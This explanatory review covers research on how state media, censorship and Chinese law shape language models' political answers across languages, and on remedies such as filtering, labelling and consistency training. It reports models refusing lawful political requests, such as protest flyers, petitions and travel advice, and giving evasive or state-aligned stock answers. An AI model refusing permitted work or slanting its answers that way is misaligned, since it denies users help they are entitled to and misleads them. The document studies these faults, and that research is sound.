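State outlets supply a far larger share of web pages in Turkmen than in Chinese, so a government whose language has little text online can have a large influence on a model without publishing much. The sample of 37 countries, with only ten in the two lowest categories, is too small to separate the effect of the amount of text in a language from that of the degree of control. The differences between categories do remain after accounting for similarity among answers about the same country.

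Critical news coverage in free countries may explain part of the pattern. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between news outlets increases the demand for negative news. A model may be more critical of Denmark when answering in Danish because Danish journalists often criticise their government. This would still be an effect of the media on the model, but not one caused by propaganda in unfree countries. The GPT models' less favourable local-language answers about the freest countries fit this explanation.

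The index is also an imperfect measure of how much text a state controls, because it covers economic pressure on the press and journalists' safety as well as politics and law. India is in the lowest category but has a large private press, much of it in English, so both the Hindi and the English answers about India draw on Indian journalism. The team got similar results with five measures from Varieties of Democracy, an academic dataset on political systems. The link was weaker for one of them, a government's technical capacity to censor the internet. The team had expected this, since a country such as Haiti has little such capacity but still limited press freedom.

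State control remains a plausible explanation despite these problems, but the study shows only a correlation across countries. Waight and colleagues rely on their work on China to explain how that correlation could arise.

### Vaccine schedules

Health ministries, like state media, publish a great deal of consistent text in one language, in the form of vaccination schedules. Waight and colleagues collected official schedules from 59 countries with 56 languages, which gave them 1,128 recommendations for when a child should receive a particular dose. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language and without naming the country, how many months old a child should be for each dose.

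All three models most often gave the age recommended in the United States, whatever the language. Where the recommendation in the user's likely country differed from the American one, the models still gave the American age between 50.8 and 68.8 per cent of the time.

To look for local influence, the team examined the 487 recommendations that differed from the American schedule. The models were more likely to give the local age when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance rose from about 8 per cent for a language with 60 per cent of its speakers in the country to about 17 per cent for one with 98 per cent.

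This supports the idea that an institution has more influence over a model in a language that few people use elsewhere. No censorship or flattery is involved, so the same mechanism can spread useful official information as well as propaganda. The model may instead be inferring the user's country from the language. A question in Korean very probably comes from someone in South Korea, so a model that knows several schedules might sensibly choose the Korean one. The more a language is confined to one country, the safer that guess is. Asking in English about South Korea's schedule would show whether the model knows it.

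### Requests to criticise a government

A model can also treat countries differently when the language stays the same. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers put seven kinds of request to ten models in March 2026, always in English and from an Australian internet address. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a leader. The last two asked the model to justify or satirise violence against the authorities.

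Half the requests concerned Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively punish criticism of those in power. The rest concerned Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The requests for each place targeted a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government in general. The Board repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

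The overall gap in refusals mentioned earlier, 34 per cent against 14, appears only in the requests for flyers and limericks. Both groups of models refused 41 per cent of requests for an opinion and more than 90 per cent of the violent requests. The Board also counted answers that gave both sides equally without choosing, and flyers that contained no criticism, as refusals, so its figures include some hedging.

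The table shows the refusal rates for flyers and limericks for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Permissive governments (%) | Restrictive governments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive governments (95 per cent interval 2.75 to 27.1). The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covered only ten places.

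### Inherited text or caution about the law

The Board could not determine what caused the differences. It suggests that weak associations in the training text may explain some of them, and that post-training probably explains the more consistent ones.

The large differences between models point towards post-training. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company and presumably learned from much the same web pages, but only one refused. In the 2026 repeat of the Chinese–English audit, by contrast, all nine models leaned the same way. A tendency shared by every developer's model is more likely to come from text that all the developers collect. Even so, all ten models in the Board's test may have learned from the web that criticising Thailand's king is dangerous, and post-training may have affected which of them act on it.

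Refusals do not follow local law closely enough for developers' legal caution to be the whole explanation. Turkey enforces restrictions on political speech, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer that the Board requested against President Erdogan. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of requests for critical material about its leaders and institutions, compared with 47.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47.5 and 7.5 per cent. Fear of prosecution gives a company little reason to refuse requests to criticize Taiwan's leaders. A more likely cause is that these models learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject, either from web text or in post-training.

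The models also showed little sign of having absorbed restrictive governments' praise of themselves. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones. They were less likely to see good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, but often because protesting was dangerous. Of the 232 answers that advised against such protests, 133 mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of the 145 that advised against protesting permissive governments.

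The Board stresses that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it gave an answer. Still, state media don't usually discourage protest by warning that the government is dangerous, while news and human rights reports do contain such warnings. The models' caution may therefore come from uncensored accounts of censorship, in which case removing every page of state media from the training text would not change it.

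The wording of the requests could also have led the models to refuse more often. Every flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have refused to avoid endangering someone handing out the flyer in Bangkok. The Board warns that a demonstrator in Brisbane might get less help too, but it did not test this. Most models refused fewer of the limerick requests, which involved no protest. Repeating the flyer requests with the protest moved to Brisbane would show how much of the gap comes from the possible danger to local protesters.

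Developers could resolve some of this uncertainty by explaining how they train their models to handle such requests. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, several companies did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked about the findings.

### The same petition in different cities

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared requests that were identical except for the place. They looked at whether refusals follow the pattern that King and colleagues found in Chinese censorship, which targeted posts that could bring a crowd together more than it targeted criticism. They did not use an index of state control.

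The study used 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, on 18 topics such as pensions and voter identification. Half asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition or a strike, and half asked for help with research and writing that one person could do alone. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in Chinese cities, in the cities of a foreign democracy and in invented towns. The table gives the percentage of English requests that the models refused.

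| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place | Organising others | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small open models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request named Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

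The Chinese models' refusals resemble the state's censorship in targeting organising, even when it poses no obvious threat. The models refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 23.6 per cent of requests to write in support of it. They also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, although censors mostly left such writing alone in 2011. The models could usually distinguish this criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, the three that never declined the task correctly labelled 95.2 per cent of these critical requests as not mobilising anyone.

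Counting only refusals would miss evasive or heavily qualified answers. The Chinese models gave such answers to 23 per cent of political requests when tested in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English.

The American models are more relevant to whether China's controls reach models built abroad, because China's rules for its own developers can't directly explain their refusals. Nearly all these refusals concerned organising people in China. Going by the percentages in the table, the models refused about 44 per cent of those requests, but they helped with the same activities elsewhere.

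Censored web text doesn't obviously explain this either, because deleting posts about protests should make a model ignorant of them rather than unwilling to help with one. The models may again have learned from uncensored text that organising in China is dangerous. Since every real comparison country was a democracy, the experiment also doesn't show whether American models' caution is specific to China. The Board's results for Thailand and Cambodia suggest that it isn't, and adding cities in Vietnam or Egypt would test this directly.

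Liu and colleagues use "guardrails" to mean whatever makes a model refuse, including post-training and separate safety filters. They do not claim to know which stage of development produced the pattern, and they list state media in the training text as a possible cause. The title of their paper therefore describes a resemblance between two sets of restrictions, and the experiment does not show that one came from the other.

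The broader comparison of developers was inconclusive. Chinese models refused more than American ones, and the gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them would make the gap at least 18.4 points larger for political requests. The comparison between places is much stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself.

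### How often chatbots repeat Kremlin narratives

Research on Russia has mostly looked at false or misleading claims. In *The Silence of the LLMs* (2025), Urman and Makhortykh compared ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Bing Chat on political figures and issues in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The chatbots differed significantly in how they withheld political information or produced false claims about it. Because they received the same questions, these differences are a reason to suspect developers' choices as well as the web. A referee for Waight and colleagues' paper cited the study as earlier evidence of political bias that depends on language. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

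A much larger audit had more reassuring results. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises the study, which the two published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December. Their system automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine, and put them to five leading models. It collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model, and measured how often they repeated Kremlin narratives, presented the Kremlin's view without correction or cited websites linked to the Kremlin.

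Fewer than 10 per cent of answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. The models sometimes cited the Pravda network, whose pages have multiplied in Common Crawl, but cited reliable news sources far more often. No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

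Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Smaller audits are less precise. If a chatbot repeats three false claims out of ten, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way, whereas for a rate of 10 per cent on 6,000 independent questions it is less than one point. But random error makes some small audits too low and others too high, so it can't explain why they would consistently overstate the problem.

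The choice of questions is a better explanation, and Greene and Shapiro also criticise audits whose questions were "opaquely selected". Researchers looking for propaganda pick claims that have spread widely, and some prompts assume that the claim is true. Suppose that a chatbot repeats 30 per cent of such claims but only 2 per cent of the propaganda behind a broad set of questions. An audit of ten famous falsehoods would accurately show how it handles the hardest cases, while an audit of thousands of questions would accurately show how often a user is likely to encounter the problem.

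### Whether Russia contradicts China

Greene and Shapiro's low rate is compatible with the Chinese–English audit, in which the Chinese answer won 84 per cent of comparisons for GPT-4o. A win rate counts even slight differences, and neither answer needs to contain propaganda. Greene and Shapiro's figure, which is below 10 per cent, counts answers that agree with a particular narrative.

An overall rate also doesn't show differences between languages. If a model agreed with Kremlin narratives in 4 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Russian ones, the average across equal numbers of each would be 8 per cent. The audit's overall result would be reassuring, even though Russian speakers would get such answers three times as often as English speakers.

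The amount of independent text also differs by subject. Journalists around the world have covered the war in Ukraine in great detail and checked many of Russia's claims about it. Far less independent text exists on whether China's local courts are fair, especially in Chinese. The training experiments suggest that state text has more influence when little other text contradicts it, so the effects should probably be weaker on questions about Ukraine than on questions about China's local courts.

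Web search may widen the difference, because a chatbot that finds a current news report can correct something it learned in training. A low rate of propaganda in search-based answers is good for users, but it is weak evidence about what the model learned from web text during training.

Greene, Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania also tested models on the rules for voting in the 2026 US election. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English, although no government had censored those rules. Some differences between languages therefore reflect weaker performance rather than censorship, so an audit of propaganda in Russian would need ordinary factual questions as a control. Asking each model the Ukraine questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English, with search on and then off, would make the results much easier to compare with those of the Chinese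 audits.

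## Comparing models built inside and outside China

Developers in China and abroad both train on text from the censored Chinese web, but those in China must also by law control what their models write. If web text alone caused the faults, models from both groups should behave in much the same way. Behavior found only in models built in China probably has another cause, and the behavior of foreign models in Chinese gives a rough idea of how much censored text affects a model without that legal requirement.

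### What the law requires

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to any service offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before release, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator. According to Pan and Xu, 238 services did this in 2024.

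A technical standard from February 2024 turns these duties into pass marks, which Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, set out.

| Type of test question | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| General questions covering every kind of risk | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused |

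Because of the last requirement, a developer can't comply by making its model refuse everything. The model has to learn where the line is.

The standard also requires developers to reject a training source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal or harmful", and it bars them from using material that China blocks, which rules out Wikipedia. During a 2025 enforcement campaign, the regulator reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources. If developers follow these rules, their training text has been censored more than the Chinese pages that a foreign crawler collects. The two groups of models therefore differ in their training text as well as in their developers' legal duties.

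### 145 questions for nine models

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and the rest in 2025. They took their 145 questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, or somewhat fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot. The table gives the results from the conversations in Chinese.

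| Model | Refused (%) | Completely inaccurate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 36 | 22 |
| Ernie Bot | 32 | Between 8 and 22 |
| ChatGLM | 10 | 8 |
| Five American models | 0–2.8 | 6–10 (GPT models only) |

The four Chinese models had the four highest refusal rates of the nine models compared. Only one of the 126 ways to pick four models out of nine gives this result, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Some refusals were also about harmless subjects. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

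The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because a model that refuses questions gives fewer answers that could be wrong. If the percentages count refusals in the total, BaiChuan was completely inaccurate on about 21 per cent of the questions it answered, and DeepSeek on about 34 per cent.

The inaccurate answers also differ from one another. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That error could come from a model trained on almost no text about him. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and that everyone should obey the law. This looks much more like an answer the developer trained it to give.

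### Could the training text explain the gap?

Chinese models may refuse more often than American ones because they learn from more Chinese text. Pan and Xu reasoned that, if so, a model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

The paper also considers whether Chinese models might be weaker or more cautious in general. Thirty of the 145 questions were about less sensitive subjects, such as regulations and top leaders, on which the censored search engine Baidu returned information. The gap between models built inside and outside China was much smaller on these questions. General caution would have affected all the questions, whereas a standard that penalises both too few and too many refusals should produce roughly this pattern.

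Pan and Xu used a version of ChatGLM from before the Measures took effect, and it refused least and wrote the longest answers of the four Chinese models. This is weaker evidence because it comes from one model, and they note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. Companies were also already restricting their chatbots before the Measures took effect in August 2023. Ito and Takaguchi cite a July 2023 *New York Times* article on how Ernie Bot handled questions about Taiwan and the 1989 crackdown.

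These results are good evidence that Chinese web text is not the main cause of refusals. The American models also learned from Chinese text but hardly ever refused. Pan and Xu note that their study can't prove that regulation is the cause because it is observational, and that training text may still contribute.

However, refusals are a poor measure of how censored training text affects a model. Such text should mainly make a model omit facts and use official wording, but Pan and Xu compared Chinese and English answers only for refusals. Some of the American models' inaccurate answers may be about facts that censors removed from the Chinese web. Checking this would require the same models' error rates in English.

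Even the refusal count may include some answers from models that lacked the information. Pan and Xu counted a short answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", "sorry" or "I do not know", so a model with no information about a dissident could have been counted with those that declined to discuss him.

The Llama experiment showed that some of what a model learns from Chinese text also affects its English answers. A model trained mostly on Chinese text might carry much more into English. The difference between its Chinese and English answers would then be small even if the training text were responsible.

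*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to look for the effect of post-training directly. The researchers trained the version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from before post-training to reproduce the post-trained version's internal activity on harmless text, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. Politically sensitive subjects about China stood out more than any other group. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 showed no such difference. Post-training had therefore affected Qwen differently on these subjects than on others. But both versions had learned from the same corpus, so comparing them can't show whether Qwen was already slanted before post-training.

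### Counting official framing as well as refusals

Newer work measures slant and refusal separately. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models that can describe pictures. Seven were Chinese, and the other two were Llama 3.2, from Meta, and Pixtral, from the French company Mistral. The researchers showed the models politically sensitive images, or named the subject in words, and collected 21,708 answers. They counted an answer as "state-aligned" if it advanced the Chinese government's account, for example by calling the tanks in Beijing in 1989 a military parade.

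| Models | State-aligned, English (%) | State-aligned, Chinese (%) | Refused, English (%) | Refused, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese | 7.1 | 18.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Two foreign | 1.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

On this measure, language matters about as much as the developer's country. Asking in Chinese multiplied the odds of a state-aligned answer by about 3.7, and the rate rose in all nine models. Chinese models gave such answers 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as foreign ones, depending on the judge. With only two foreign models, that difference was not statistically significant. Pan and Xu found that the developer's country matters much more than the language, but this may be true only of refusals, not of slant.

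In the table, foreign models answering in Chinese gave state-aligned answers about a third as often as Chinese models did. If the foreign models get this slant from censored text, that text can produce perhaps a third of the slant that the text and Chinese law produce together. The share could easily be smaller, because the models may also adapt their answers to readers who seem to be in China, or reflect ordinary opinion among people who write in Chinese.

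The rates are uncertain. Three human experts agreed only moderately on which answers were state-aligned, and the main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts had flagged. If it missed cases at a similar rate in both languages, all the figures would be too low, but the comparison would not change much.

Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen picture models, refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 per cent, while state-aligned answers rose from 4.8 to 33.0 per cent. Counting only refusals would misleadingly suggest that the models were becoming more open. The four models differ in size and design, so this trend doesn't prove that Alibaba changed its approach on purpose.

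Recent text models from China are still heavily restricted. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set in Chinese, and a model judged 98 of the answers to be censored. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a Taiwanese news digest, notes that Interpretic distributes an uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B and did not name the model that judged the answers. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found that only 17 to 41 per cent of the answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

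Many other models show little sign of refusing criticism of China in particular. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how willing 19 models were to help with 50 true claims critical of China and with ordinary political claims. For ten of the models, willingness was less than ten percentage points lower for the claims about China. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with the claims about China (83 per cent) than with the ordinary ones (70 per cent). Foreign models can therefore lean towards the Chinese government's views when asked in Chinese and still be willing to discuss what its censors remove.

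### DeepSeek-R1 against GPT-4o

Waight and colleagues put their audit questions to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and GPT-4o, an American one, and used a language model to judge which answer was more favourable to China. The judge chose DeepSeek-R1's answer on 99 per cent of the questions, and the result was the same in English and Chinese.

GPT-4o's own Chinese answers had beaten its English ones in 84 per cent of comparisons, so DeepSeek-R1 was nearly always the more favourable even when compared with GPT-4o's friendlier side. The two percentages look similar, but they imply very different odds:

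84 / 16 ≈ 5 to 1, and 99 / 1 = 99 to 1.

Under the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The odds that DeepSeek-R1's Chinese answers beat GPT-4o's English answers should therefore be about 520 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the change of language accounts for roughly a quarter of this gap and the change of model for the rest.

This is close to the estimate of a third from the picture models, but both estimates are crude. Win rates don't show how large a difference is, and the comparison involves only one model from each country. DeepSeek also chose different training text from OpenAI, so the larger part of the distance can't be attributed entirely to post-training under Chinese law. Still, both estimates suggest that foreign models absorb a slant from Chinese text that is much smaller than the full slant of Chinese models, though not negligible.

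### Building on a Chinese model

Many companies outside China start from a Chinese model, because Chinese developers let anyone download the weights of some of their best models. Qwen has been downloaded more than 3 billion times, and CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) names Airbnb and Uber among Qwen's American users.

Liu and colleagues point out that a filter on a company's servers affects only people who use that service, while a restriction in a model's weights is present in every copy. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found restrictions in the weights of the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1. They gathered about 10,030 questions in English that R1 censored but that three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it skipped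 the reasoning, and in 97.3 per cent of cases it gave a stock answer praising China's position. Only 2.7 per cent were explicit refusals, so a search for apologies would have missed nearly all of this censorship. The team kept only questions that R1 censored, so the figures show what form the censorship takes, not how often it occurs.

Further training sometimes removes such behaviour, but not always. Ito and Takaguchi tested four models that Japanese companies had made by training Qwen further, mostly on Japanese text. They asked the models 300 questions in Chinese from an official test set published by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University, and searched the answers for phrases that signal refusal or reservation.

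| Models | Refused or answered with reservation (%) |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7 |
| Japanese model A | 0 |
| Japanese model B | 0 |
| Japanese model C | 11.0 |
| Japanese model D | 35.7 |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8 |

Some of these refusals would be reasonable in any country. One question, for example, asks how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence. Llama 2 13B, which is not derived from a Chinese model, refused or hedged on 21.3 per cent of the questions. The wording of the answers is better evidence of inheritance. Model C is a Japanese company's product, yet it wrote that separatism violates the constitution of the People's Republic of China.

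Ito and Takaguchi could not determine why two of the four models showed no refusals, since all four had received similar further training. The companies may have started from different versions of Qwen. Alibaba publishes some models both before and after post-training, and a model built on the earlier version does not inherit the refusals taught in post-training. It would still inherit any slant from the corpus, but a search for refusals would not find it.

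Evidence from 2026 suggests that restrictions still survive when developers abroad build on Chinese models. In *Guided Intelligence*, a report published in February by the research group China Media Project, Colville, Yang and colleagues questioned models from ten companies, including some built abroad on Chinese ones. None was completely free of official lines. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the Japanese company Abeja's model, which is based on Qwen2.5, answered in Chinese. In one attempt it described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud and said that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position.

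NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on DeepSeek's V3. When Colville and colleagues asked it in English about Taiwan's history "as its own country", they got a balanced answer. When they misspelt "its" as "it's", the model replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. NurAI's developers had apparently kept the official line out of some answers without removing it from the model. These tests were qualitative, with about three attempts per question, so they show that restrictions can persist when other developers reuse a model, but not how often this happens.

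Restrictions can also spread through distillation, training one model on another's answers to pass on its abilities. Ko cites Naseh and colleagues' finding that R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it. But DeepSeek released those models itself, and some of them started from Qwen, which has its own restrictions. The closest case outside China is NVIDIA's Nemotron, whose answers about Taiwan differed widely between scripts and whose post-training data came partly from Chinese models. Nobody has yet shown that those data caused the difference.

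Comparing answers across languages can help show whether a model built outside China got its slant from a Chinese model or from web text. A slant learned from Chinese web text should be strongest in Chinese, but one inherited from a Chinese model's post-training need not be. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3's English answers aggressively defended the government's conduct in Xinjiang, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. An American or Japanese model with that pattern probably got it from a Chinese model, and filtering state media out of its own training text would do little to change it.

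## Trials of ways to correct the gaps

A developer can try to correct these faults by changing the text before training, or by using post-training to change how the model responds. The developer can also change the text the model is given, or how the model reasons, when a user asks a question. Remedies applied after the initial training are easier to test, because few researchers can afford to retrain a large model on different text.

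### Deleting official text

Deleting state-coordinated media would remove little Chinese training data, because the pages that match it make up only 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. A developer would have to search for these pages by wording, since blocking government and news sites would catch only about 12 per cent of them.

A search by wording also catches pages that are not propaganda. A page counts as a match if at least a tenth of it comes from a state article, and Waight and colleagues suggest that news outlets outside China may quote scripted articles directly. Deleting every match could therefore remove some independent journalism. For some political keywords, it would remove almost a quarter of all pages. Deleting only the copied passages would do less damage, but neither method would remove paraphrases.

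There is little evidence on how much filtering out state media would help. In the Llama experiment, the team trained one copy of the model on general Chinese web text after removing everything that resembled state media. Its answers still became more favourable to China. Filtering might remove the extra effect of the scripts but leave the rest of the shift in China's favour.

A filter also cannot restore what censors deleted. It can even make the problem worse, because the official account is sometimes the only one. A developer who deleted scripted articles would leave the model with almost no Chinese newspaper coverage of COVID-19 from early January 2020. The experiments with filtered biology papers suggest that the model would then contain very little information about the subject, unless its training data included the facts in another language.

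### Labelling it instead

A developer could also keep the official text but label it, for example by putting the outlet's name and owner at the top of each page. The model would then learn to distinguish how the state writes from how people write in general. It could still explain the government's position, which a model that had never read state media might do badly.

In the example of the phrase about China's political system, "democratic" followed the phrase in 80 of 100 ordinary pages and in all 100 scripted copies, so a model trained on the mixture gives it a probability of 180/200, or 0.9. If every scripted copy carries a label, the model can learn a probability of 0.8 for pages without one, and the developer can leave the label out when users ask questions.

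But suppose the labels depend on web addresses and reach only 12 of the 100 copies. The other 88 remain mixed in with the ordinary pages, so the probability for unlabelled text is (80 + 88)/(100 + 88), or 0.89, and the labels have made almost no difference. Labelling therefore requires searching for copies by their wording, just as deletion does.

### The cost in a small language

Filtering removes a much larger share of the corpus when a language has little text online. According to figures from Li and colleagues, about 29,500 of the 166,000 Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 come from state media, including about 17,300 from outlets rated as controlled. The table shows how different remedies would change the corpus.

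| Change to the Uyghur corpus | Pages | Share from controlled outlets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 166,000 | 10.4 |
| Delete all state media | 136,500 | 0 |
| Delete controlled outlets only | 148,700 | 0 |
| Use controlled pages half as often | 157,400 (effective) | 5.5 |
| Add 20,000 independent pages | 186,000 | 9.3 |
| Add 166,000 independent pages | 332,000 | 5.2 |

Halving the controlled share by adding text would take as many new pages as the whole corpus now contains, whereas deleting about 9,100 controlled pages would also halve it. But deletion leaves the model with less Uyghur text to learn from, and any news articles removed are probably among the better-edited pages.

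The ratings count Radio Free Asia as controlled, although its Uyghur service reported extensively on the detention camps in Xinjiang. So a filter that relied on the ratings alone could discard some of the few Uyghur pages that contradict the Chinese government.

### Adding what is missing

Developers can restore facts that censors removed from Chinese-language text only by adding new text, some of which already exists. China Digital Times keeps an independent archive of material censored from the Chinese internet, and Yang and colleagues took several of their test images from it. King and colleagues' 2011 collection of social media posts is another source. Newspapers in Taiwan and in Chinese communities abroad cover many of the same events, and developers could also translate reports from English.

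The amount of text a developer needs to add depends on whether coverage is missing or slanted. For a protest that no surviving page mentions, a few hundred restored posts might be enough, since no other text competes with them. Correcting slant takes far more text. If a subject has 100,000 official pages and 20,000 independent ones, a developer would need another 80,000 independent pages just to match the number of official ones.

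Each source also has its own bias. An archive of deleted posts contains only those that censors disliked and its editors thought worth saving, so it isn't a fair sample of Chinese opinion. Some of the people who wrote the posts live in China under their real names, and a model that memorised the posts could expose them again. Translations of foreign press articles add facts but also carry over the press's choice of subjects.

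Taiwanese text is the largest obvious source, but it has practical limits. Ko notes that mainland China has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan, and that web crawls may miss much of the text on Taiwanese forums such as PTT and Dcard. Taiwan's strict copyright law is another obstacle. Taiwan tightened the law after the United States put the island on a priority watch list for piracy in 1989, and some people read its broad definition of "reproduction" as covering the supply of protected works for AI training.

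Ko proposes either exempting AI training from copyright or setting up collective licensing, in which one body would sell permission on behalf of many publishers. Either would make Taiwanese text easier to use. Without such a change, the law restricts the copying of independent writing, while state outlets leave theirs free to copy.

Some models answer quite differently in Traditional and Simplified characters, so adding more Taiwanese text could improve answers in Traditional but do much less for the intended users, who write in Simplified. A developer could also include a copy of each page converted to Simplified characters, which would be easy to test on a small model.

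### Training a model to agree with itself

Other remedies leave the corpus alone and train the finished model to give the same answer in every language. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, do this without telling the model which answer is right. For each question, they combine the probabilities that the model gives to an answer in two languages:

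new probability ∝ probability in this language × (probability in the other language)^β.

The symbol ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to one. The strength β controls how much the other language influences the answer, and the team sets it separately for each language. If the two strengths multiply to one, the same answer ranks highest in both languages.

Suppose a model can answer the question "Is China a democracy?" with only "no" or "it depends". These probabilities of "no" are invented, but the changes in them follow from the formula.

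| Setting | Asked in Chinese (%) | Asked in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 80 |
| Equal strengths (1 and 1) | 31 | 31 |
| English favoured (2 for Chinese, ½ for English) | 64 | 57 |
| Chinese favoured (½ for Chinese, 2 for English) | 18 | 5 |

With equal strengths, the model becomes perfectly consistent, but English speakers now usually get the vaguer answer because the model had assigned a higher probability to its answer in Chinese. Alignment can therefore spread a slant or remove it, and which happens can depend on the strengths the developer chooses.

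The method works well on ordinary knowledge. The team tested nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in 26 languages altogether. The table shows results for three of them on MMMLU, a set of general knowledge questions that people translated from English into 14 languages.

| Model | Consistency | Accuracy in English (%) | Accuracy in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 → 79.2 | 72.5 → 76.5 | 58.1 → 67.7 |
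| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 → 70.3 | 57.3 → 64.8 | 45.8 → 53.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 → 78.8 | 76.6 → 77.0 | 67.3 → 68.6 |

The gains in accuracy suggest that this kind of training could help with facts that a model can give in English but often fails to give in Chinese. The newest of the three models gained least. For comparison, the team tried CALM, an earlier method that trains a model towards its most consistent answer across languages. CALM made Llama more consistent but lowered its accuracy outside English by five percentage points.

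None of these questions was chosen to test political slant, and political questions often have no agreed answer to check against. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) studies everyday culture, another subject without right answers. For example, a model might recommend Shakespeare to a British user who asks in English, but Cervantes when the same user asks in Spanish. The paper's method asks the model each question in eight languages, takes the most common answer, and trains the model to prefer it in all eight.

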